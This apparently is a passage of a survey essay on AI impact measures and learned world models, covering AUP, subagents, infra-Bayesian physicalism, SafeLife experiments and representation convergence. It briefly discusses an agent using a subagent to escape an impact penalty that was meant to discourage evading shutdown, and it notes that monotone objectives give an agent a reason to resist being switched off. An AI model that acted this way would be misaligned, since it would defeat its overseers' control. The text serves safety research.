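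Their own classes also seem to depend on a frame. They acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. They list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although engineers normally use both names for a device that switches a heater fully on or fully off. They may have two different devices in mind. A thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees and off at 20 needs memory, because at 19 degrees its output depends on whether the heater was already running. But if the Class II example differs by including the feedback through the room, the class depends on where someone drew the boundary.

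An impact measure can avoid most of this dispute. AUP's formula requires a list of actions, a model of their effects and a definition of doing nothing. It works the same way whether or not the robot is an agent, so the designer can stipulate that the agent's actions are, for example, the commands sent to the robot's six motors. If the stipulation stops matching what the robot does, the measure becomes unreliable.

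### Subagents and redrawn boundaries

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines what happens when an agent builds a subagent, a second device that acts on its behalf. An impact measure tied to one named robot scores what that robot can do. If the robot's subagent breaks every vase in the street, the score changes only to the extent that the damage changes the robot's own abilities.

How much this matters depends on the measure's purpose. A penalty for losing abilities still works, because it applies even if the robot has built a device. A penalty for gaining power is easier to undermine, because the device can hold the power instead of the robot. AUP penalises both losses and gains, so it may still discourage losses but do much less to discourage gains. This is a serious weakness, because Turner and colleagues included gains in order to penalise a robot for evading shutdown.

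To fix this by redrawing the boundary to include the device, the designer would need a rule for what to include, and she would have to write it before she knew what the robot might build. A rule that included everything the robot influences would also include the owner, who reads its reports.

A rule based on shared goals looks more promising. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve, so it would count the robot and a device with the same goal as one agent. But they found that it makes a mistake in an assistance game, a standard model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It treats the human and the robot as a single agent because they share a goal. An impact measure that used this grouping would count the owner's abilities as the robot's, and might then penalise the robot when a visitor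 gives the owner a new tool. A device with a slightly different goal would still fall outside the agent's boundary.

Widening the boundary can also reduce a penalty the designer wanted to keep. If the device has a repair tool, the robot and the device together lose nothing when the robot breaks the vase, just as the robot and the owner lost nothing when the designer treated them as one agent.

Measures that don't refer to the agent's abilities depend less on identifying the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of questions are about the world, so a change counts whether the AI or something it built caused it. Their baseline refers to the AI only through the event of a signal switching it on, so nobody has to track what the AI has become since. A measure of the owner's options also counts her losses regardless of which machine caused them. Both kinds of measure still have the drawbacks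 described earlier.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent's own picture of the world can also do without the Cartesian boundary. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, sets out a mathematical theory of such agents. It starts from the problem that the laws of physics give no observer a special role. A Cartesian agent has to supplement those laws with bridge rules, which translate physical quantities into its observations and its actions into physical events. For the robot, a bridge rule would specify which electrical charges in the room are the pixels of its camera.

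Bridge rules make hypotheses about the world more complicated and distort the agent's judgement of which hypotheses are simple. If somebody throws a towel over a Cartesian robot's camera, every pixel goes black. This event is simple to describe in pixels, so the robot will give some weight to the hypothesis that everything in the world behaves differently once all the pixels are black. That hypothesis is very complicated to describe in physical terms, because the camera is one small object among many.

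In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes possible physical states together with the possible outputs of computer programs, including the agent's own source code. The agent treats the output of a program as uncertain, much as a person may be unsure of the hundredth digit of pi. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running.

Take a single program that outputs 1 for "drive straight on" or 0 for "go round". Suppose that the hypothesis gives the vase a 90% chance of breaking if the output is 1 and a 10% chance if it is 0. The total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is

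½ × (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8

The bridge transform then gives a probability of at least 0.8 that the room is running the program. For the remaining 0.2, the vase ends up the same whatever the program outputs, so the program may or may not be running. If the two distributions were identical, the room might not be running the program at all. The agent is wherever the physical world depends on the output of its source code, and a hypothesis can contain one copy of the agent, several or none.

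Ordinary probabilities would not work here, because an agent already certain of a program's output would conclude that the universe was running the program, just as the universe always seems to be "running" 2 + 2. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, which represents some beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

Their loss function, which is utility with the sign reversed, depends on which programs are running and what those programs output. For an agent that wants diamonds, the designer chooses a theory of physics that defines diamond and a program that simulates the theory. A history containing diamonds is real if the universe is running the computation that corresponds to it. A designer could try to treat vases the same way. The objective would not depend on the robot's sensors or on the physical theory it currently believes, so she could keep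 the same objective when either changed.

Some dependence on concepts remains. Kosoy and Appel say that diamond could be defined by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure, and that these definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others. They regard the choice as a matter of definition. An objective can also still refer to the agent. "Maximise Alice's happiness" does not mention the agent's source code, whereas "maximise my own happiness" does, because the code specifies what "my" refers to. The code identifies a program rather than a body, so "my" would cover an exact copy of the robot but not a device running different software, and the subagent problem would return.

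Kosoy and Appel also ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs the world is running. In their mathematics, if a hypothesis includes a fact about a program's output, then under that hypothesis the physical world determines that fact. This looks subjective, because the hypothesis is only what the agent believes. They reply that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned the hypothesis, the world contains that information, and another agent who knew this would have to agree. They present this as a possibility that needs more theory.

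The theory's main drawback is its monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that the world is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look might always reveal the program.

Suppose two histories are possible, one in which the vase stays intact and one in which it breaks. An objective can rank the first above the second. But it must rank a universe running neither history as the worst, and a universe running both as at least as good as one running only the first. More generally, it must always rank the destruction of everything as the worst outcome, and it can never count adding a separate world as bad, however much suffering that world contains. For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist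 being switched off.

People don't seem to have preferences like this, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something strange. She and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the formalism. They expect an AI system that learned a person's goals in this form would usually act close to how the person wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and an even worse future, though they think something else would already have gone terribly wrong by then.

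## What learned world models represent

Impact measures and world-state objectives both need a set of states, and in most of the examples so far a programmer or designer specified it. A robot in a real living room would have to learn its own. Training gives it a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises its observations and helps it predict what will happen next. If every well-trained system learned much the same latent state, a designer could define a penalty or a goal on it without choosing a perspective herself.

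### How the training target decides what to keep

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) sorts learned world models by what their latent states are for. A latent state compresses everything the agent has observed and done so far. A sufficiency constraint specifies what the compressed state must still make possible, such as predicting the next image or choosing the best action. Training can discard any information not needed for that purpose. Kim concludes that the best model for acting is the one whose state matches the task, not the one that preserves the most information. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) likewise defines a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables.

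The table applies this idea to the vase. The last column is an inference.

| Training target | What the latent state has to keep | When it would keep the vase's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image | Whatever affects many pixels | If there is room left for small objects |
| Predicting an encoding of the next image | Whatever makes later encodings predictable | If the encoding includes it |
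| Predicting reward and value | Whatever affects the task | If the task depends on it |
| Predicting the robot's own body | Whatever affects its joints and gripper | If the vase or its shards get in the way |
| Tracking separate objects | Persistent objects and their relations | If the vase counts as an object and its condition as a property |

Reconstruction favours large objects, although it seems the most neutral target because it favours no task. In the sunny room, breaking the vase changed 40 pixels of the camera image and closing the blinds changed 4,000. Suppose a model can store only one yes-or-no fact, and each object is equally likely to be in either condition. Guessing the vase's condition gets 20 pixels wrong on average, while guessing the position of the blinds gets 2,000 wrong, so training will make the model store the position of the blinds.

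Other models predict a learned encoding of the next image instead of its pixels. The encoding can leave out details such as flickering light, but the designer then relies on the encoder to keep the details that matter.

Value-equivalent models go further and keep only what affects the calculation of future reward. The best-known example is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays games at a superhuman level without being given their rules. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes MuZero as learning an implicit model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. Two board positions can therefore share a latent state if they lead to the same rewards and the same best moves.

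Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, built a task-centric model on top of a general-purpose image encoder. They argue that a robot crossing a room needs the layout and the movable objects, but not the colour of the walls. Their definition of a task-centric state refers to the robot's own body. The state must predict the future positions of its joints and gripper as well as the full history would, and it must preserve their present positions. A robot with a different body could need a different state, so the definition is position-dependent. (The model also has a second group of variables that help reconstruct the image encoding. These might record the vase, but the definition does not require it.)

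Object-centric models give each persistent object its own set of variables, which would suit a measure like Turner's whitelist. But whether a model treats a vase of flowers as one object or several still depends on training, and a model could track a vase's position without recording a crack in it.

An exact belief state, which real systems only approximate, is the nearest thing to a neutral latent state in Kim's scheme. It gives the correct probability of every underlying state given the agent's history. Together with a known model of the environment, it is enough to find the best action under any reward defined on those underlying states. It would serve the owner's goals as well as the robot's, so it is not interest-dependent. It is still position-dependent, because it summarises what one robot has observed, and concept-dependent, because somebody has to list the underlying states.

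Kim points out that a state can be enough to predict every future observation and still lose distinctions that matter for reward. For example, a model that treats the heirloom and its secret copy as the same object will never mispredict what the camera shows as a result.

A model trained only on recordings may also fail to learn what would happen if the agent acted differently. This is a particular problem for impact measures because most baselines describe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If every recording shows the agent at work, the model may be unable to predict this well.

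### A perfect model without a vase

The robot from the first example earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes four moves, and the vase stands on the second square. When the robot reaches that square, two moves remain, so it can expect 10 − 2 = 8 more points, whether it has just broken the vase or the owner snatched the vase away in time.

A model whose latent state records only the positions of the robot and the box predicts every future reward exactly. By the standard of value equivalence, this model is perfect, and adding the vase to its latent state would waste capacity.

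Suppose the designer calculates an impact penalty from this latent state. The distance between "vase intact" and "vase broken" is zero, because they are the same latent state. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is also zero, because the robot can still reach every position it could reach before. The AUP penalty is zero for any list of auxiliary goals defined on the latent state, because none of these goals can depend on whether the vase is intact. The robot vacuum cleaners had the same problem because their state representations were incomplete. One could blame poor engineering for that, but this model fully meets its training target.

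If an intact vase slowed the robot down, the model would have to represent the vase, but only as something that requires an extra move, so breaking it would count as an improvement.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, make this dependence on goals part of their definition of a state. They define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience, and a state as a group of all those that the agent ranks equally. For example, a person might sort objects by whether they are edible when hungry and by whether they will burn when cold. They applied the idea to rats choosing between two wells of sugar water. They estimated how much each rat cared about the size of the reward, the delay and which side it was on, then used these estimates to divide the rat's experience into states. In the one rat whose data they show, reaction times varied with these states but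 not consistently with the number of trials completed.

On this account, if a robot's reward depends only on the box, its world model has no state in which the vase is broken. An impact measure defined on the model's states would also leave out the vase, even though the designer added the measure to correct for that omission in the reward.

### Distances between latent states

Even if training preserves information about the vase's condition, a penalty based on distance needs a distance between "intact" and "broken". Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method recovers the true latent state up to an invertible smooth transformation. The method recovers the part they align with the robot's body more exactly, up to an affine map, which can shift, rotate or stretch it.

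This guarantee covers information but not distance. Suppose two models both store the vase's condition as 0 or 1, but one stores the position of the blinds as 0 or 1 and the other stores it as 0 or 10. Either code can be translated into the other without loss, and both models can make identical predictions. In the first model, breaking the vase and closing the blinds each change the state by a distance of 1. In the second, closing the blinds changes it by 10, so a robot penalised for distance would choose breaking the vase over closing the blinds.

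Robots can still plan well using such distances. For some tasks, Fu and colleagues give their system a picture of the goal, and it searches for actions that bring its predicted latent state close to the picture's. A distance of zero means the same thing in either code, so a robot that can reach the goal exactly will look for the same final state in both. But an impact penalty has to compare nonzero distances, which depend on the code.

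Measures based on reachability avoid this problem when the set of states is finite, because renaming the states does not change which ones the robot can reach. They still depend on how finely the model divides the world, as the nine orientations of the vase showed.

### AUP in SafeLife

The best-known attempt to base an impact measure on a learned encoding used SafeLife, a test environment built on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns in the game can develop chaotically. When Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the environment in *SafeLife 1.0*, they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change by themselves.

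Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took up the problem about six months later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Turner had first tested AUP in gridworlds with dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Cells next to the agent don't come to life or die on their own, so it can also disturb a pattern just by approaching. Its reward depends on making grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells do not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

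Random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers took a single auxiliary goal from an encoder. The training had three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting screen images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. They limited the compressed version to one number.
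2. They treated that number as a reward and trained a network for a million steps to estimate how much of it the agent could obtain from any situation.
3. They trained a new agent on the real task, with AUP's usual penalty calculated from this one goal.

To find out what the encoder contributed, they repeated the experiment with a random projection, which turns the image into one number by adding up its pixels with random weights. The table gives side effects as a percentage of those caused by an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

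| Task | AUP with the encoder | AUP with a random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Clearly worse than with the encoder |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Slightly worse than with the encoder |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 52% |

On the last task, the agent with the encoder also earned 11% more reward than the ordinary agent. It earned less on the third.

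The encoder helped on every task, although most of the benefit on the last one did not depend on it. As with the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues suspected that losing a pattern would change how well the agent could achieve almost any goal. They could not explain why using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, when more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They also did not establish what the encoder's one number represented.

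The experiment also included a simple state-distance penalty, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting value. On the second and third tasks, where the surroundings stayed still, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than with AUP but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

These results show that a designer can reduce some kinds of damage without telling the agent which objects matter, but not that the encoder found a neutral description. The encoder learned from images of a game that draws every living cell clearly, so the fragile objects were easy to detect. It would be much more likely to miss a cracked heirloom in a camera image. The researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and in a separate experiment side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. Tong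 and colleagues' later work on self-imagination returned to small gridworlds.

### What a general agent has to learn

A robot that only delivers boxes doesn't need to represent the vase, but a robot that has to achieve many different goals may need to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes, even if nobody designed it to have one.

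A goal can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. It can also allow alternatives, so that the agent succeeds if it completes either of two sequences. The depth n is the greatest number of steps in a sequence. The failure rate δ (delta) measures how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success on every goal is at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

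The researchers can extract the model just by giving the agent various goals and observing what it chooses. For example, a door might sometimes stick when a robot pushes it. The researchers could give the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by having the door stick at most k times in a series of pushes or by having it stick more than k times. If the robot has to commit to one of these at the start, a competent robot will pick the more likely one. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the door sticks.

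If P is the true probability of a change from one state to another after a given action, the estimate from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.1 has a maximum error of about 0.045. A probability of 0.001 has a maximum error of about 0.0047, which is nearly five times the probability itself. As Richens and colleagues note, an imperfect agent therefore doesn't have to learn about rare events. If the robot breaks a vase once in a thousand crossings, it could be competent without having learned that this happens.

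They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

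The result explains why a general agent might represent vases when MuZero would not. If the goals include "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken", the agent has to learn what changes one into the other, regardless of which one anyone wants. A general agent's model therefore depends less on particular interests, because it has to work for people with different goals.

The theorem from Richens and colleagues doesn't remove concept-dependence, because it starts from a given set of states and defines the goals on those states. An agent could meet its conditions perfectly for a list of robot positions and learn nothing about vases. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities of moving between the listed states. They do not recover the agent's own subjective model or claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also leaves some causal facts undetermined. If two variables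 change together, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which of them affects the other.

The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. This is false if a vase can be broken and nobody can mend it, so the theorem as stated does not cover irreversible damage. This limitation matters especially for impact measures, although the researchers do not discuss the assumption in these terms.

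The original theorem also requires a fully observed environment and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both requirements, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that choose at random. The paper also gives a limiting case in which every state produces the same observation. The best behaviour then doesn't depend on how the states change, so nobody can recover the probabilities from it.

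### Whether different models converge

A designer who cannot derive the right set of states from an agent's competence might hope that different systems arrive at the same set. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by describing images, text and brain activity as projections of one reality. Systems that learn enough from any of these should approach the same representation of it.

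To test this, researchers give two models the same inputs and compare which inputs each model represents as similar. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the whole pattern of similarities. Local measures count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size alone can inflate similarity scores. Models that represent each input with more numbers look more alike under the global measures, even if they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers, so they are more likely to have a good match by chance.

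Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its representation of a vase might be paired with the other model's representation of a train. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance. With 1,001 inputs and 10 neighbours each, for instance, two unrelated models share 10/1,000 of their neighbours on average, or 1%. After the correction, the global measures no longer showed much convergence. The overlap in neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match between models.

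Two models might agree that an intact vase is more like a jug than like a heap of shards, yet disagree about how large a change it is to break the vase. This disagreement is a problem for using a shared distance as an impact measure.

Global convergence is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove the global trend, because it is applied to the best match across layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes it hard to interpret the difference between their results.

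Most of this evidence comes from models of images and text, which do not have to predict the effects of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that do. They trained predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and an object-pushing task. Each predictor received its images through one of several ready-made encoders, and the researchers compared the predictors using shared neighbours.

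The encoders were already somewhat similar. The predictors had not just inherited this similarity, because their own similarity usually fell after the first round of training and then often rose again by the tenth. The researchers could also splice layers from one predictor into another with a small adapter, and several of the combined models still planned well. However, the predictor that used an older encoder, a convolutional network, never came to resemble the others. The encoder's architecture therefore made a lasting difference, even though all the predictors had the same design, training objective and environments.

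### A shared world or shared data

Williams thought that convergence among investigators would support an absolute conception only if they converged because of how things are. AI models might instead agree because their training data reflect a shared human perspective. They often learn from photographs people took and sentences people wrote. Cameras record roughly the colours human eyes can see, and people tend to photograph and write about what interests them.

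Some of the similarity exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random weights had an average CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture. After training, the models agreed most in the layers that process the input and on the problems they failed to solve.

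*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped together concepts that come up in the same contexts, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. This would be expected if the models had learned more about which words occur together than about what the words mean, but the paper leaves the explanation open.

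*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there is no agreement about what the models are converging to. It also says that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs researchers use for the comparison. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. For a photograph of a vase, that structure would include the camera and the photographer as well as the vase.

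A more convincing test would compare systems that share as little as possible. One could learn from sonar and another from touch, with different tasks and architectures. If both separated intact vases from broken ones, it would be harder to attribute the similarity to how people take photographs. This result still would not settle the weights, because systems can draw all the same distinctions and give them different importance.

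### Natural latents

Wentworth's work on natural latents, much of it with David Lorell, approaches the same question mathematically. It includes a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions about some observations using different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which a variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in the other's. This would help with the pointers problem, at least for variables that meet the conditions.

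Take two photographs of the vase, X₁ and X₂, from different cameras. A latent variable is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Redundancy:** anyone can work out its value from either photograph alone.
- **Mediation:** once its value is known, neither photograph gives any further information about the other.

Whether the vase is intact meets the first condition if both cameras can see the vase clearly. It meets the second if the photographs share no other information, such as the lighting in the room.

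The main step of the proof shows that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy, even if M and R come from different agents' models. Each photograph alone determines R. So if R were still uncertain once M was known, the first photograph would give further information about the second, which mediation rules out. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so if two agents each have one for the same photographs, each latent determines the other, and they carry the same information.

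An alien could therefore describe the vase with a billion variables for its molecules and have no word for "vase". If those variables fully explained why the two photographs agree, they would still determine whether the vase was intact. Real photographs satisfy the conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions of the theorem that allow for small errors.

This is the strongest reason to think that some concepts don't depend on who uses them, and it holds even if the agents' architectures differ. But the theorem applies only to agents that make the same predictions about the same observations, divided into the same parts. A value-equivalent robot that delivers boxes doesn't predict photographs, so the theorem doesn't imply that it represents the vase. The theorem also doesn't cover the difference between the heirloom and its copy, because no photograph shows which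 is which.

The theorem also does not determine how much weight an impact measure should give each variable. Whether the blinds are open could be as natural a variable as whether the vase is intact.

### Subjects with different world models

The discussion so far has been about when systems will agree. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) argues that disagreement is normal even among rational observers of the same events, and rejects the expectation that anyone who reasons well from the same information should reach roughly the same conclusion.

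His argument concerns what happens before inference. An observer has limited time, memory and opportunities to act, so cannot estimate everything. Something becomes a target of inference only if the observer can build a state representation that contains enough information about it. In a public controversy, one person may see a safety risk while another sees a question of civil rights. Each can reason well about what they are tracking but miss what the other notices.

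This description fits the physicist, the robot and the owner, who each measured something different about the broken vase. More data about the fall would not have led the robot to estimate the owner's loss, because its model did not represent that loss.

The convergence experiments do not refute this, because they give every model the same inputs, and the models have usually learned to do similar things with them. The natural latents theorem also assumes that both agents predict the same observations, whereas Takahashi asks why observers come to predict different things. His paper is largely conceptual, however, and offers a research programme more than evidence that people's disagreements arise in this way.

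Takahashi proposes that world models are aligned when each can process what the other represents, even if the two never agree. A map translates one subject's state representation into the other's, and a transformation loss measures what the translation leaves out. For the robot that models only positions, the loss would include the vase's entire condition. A designer could use the loss to find gaps in the robot's model before choosing a penalty, but she would have to calculate it starting from the owner's representation of the room.
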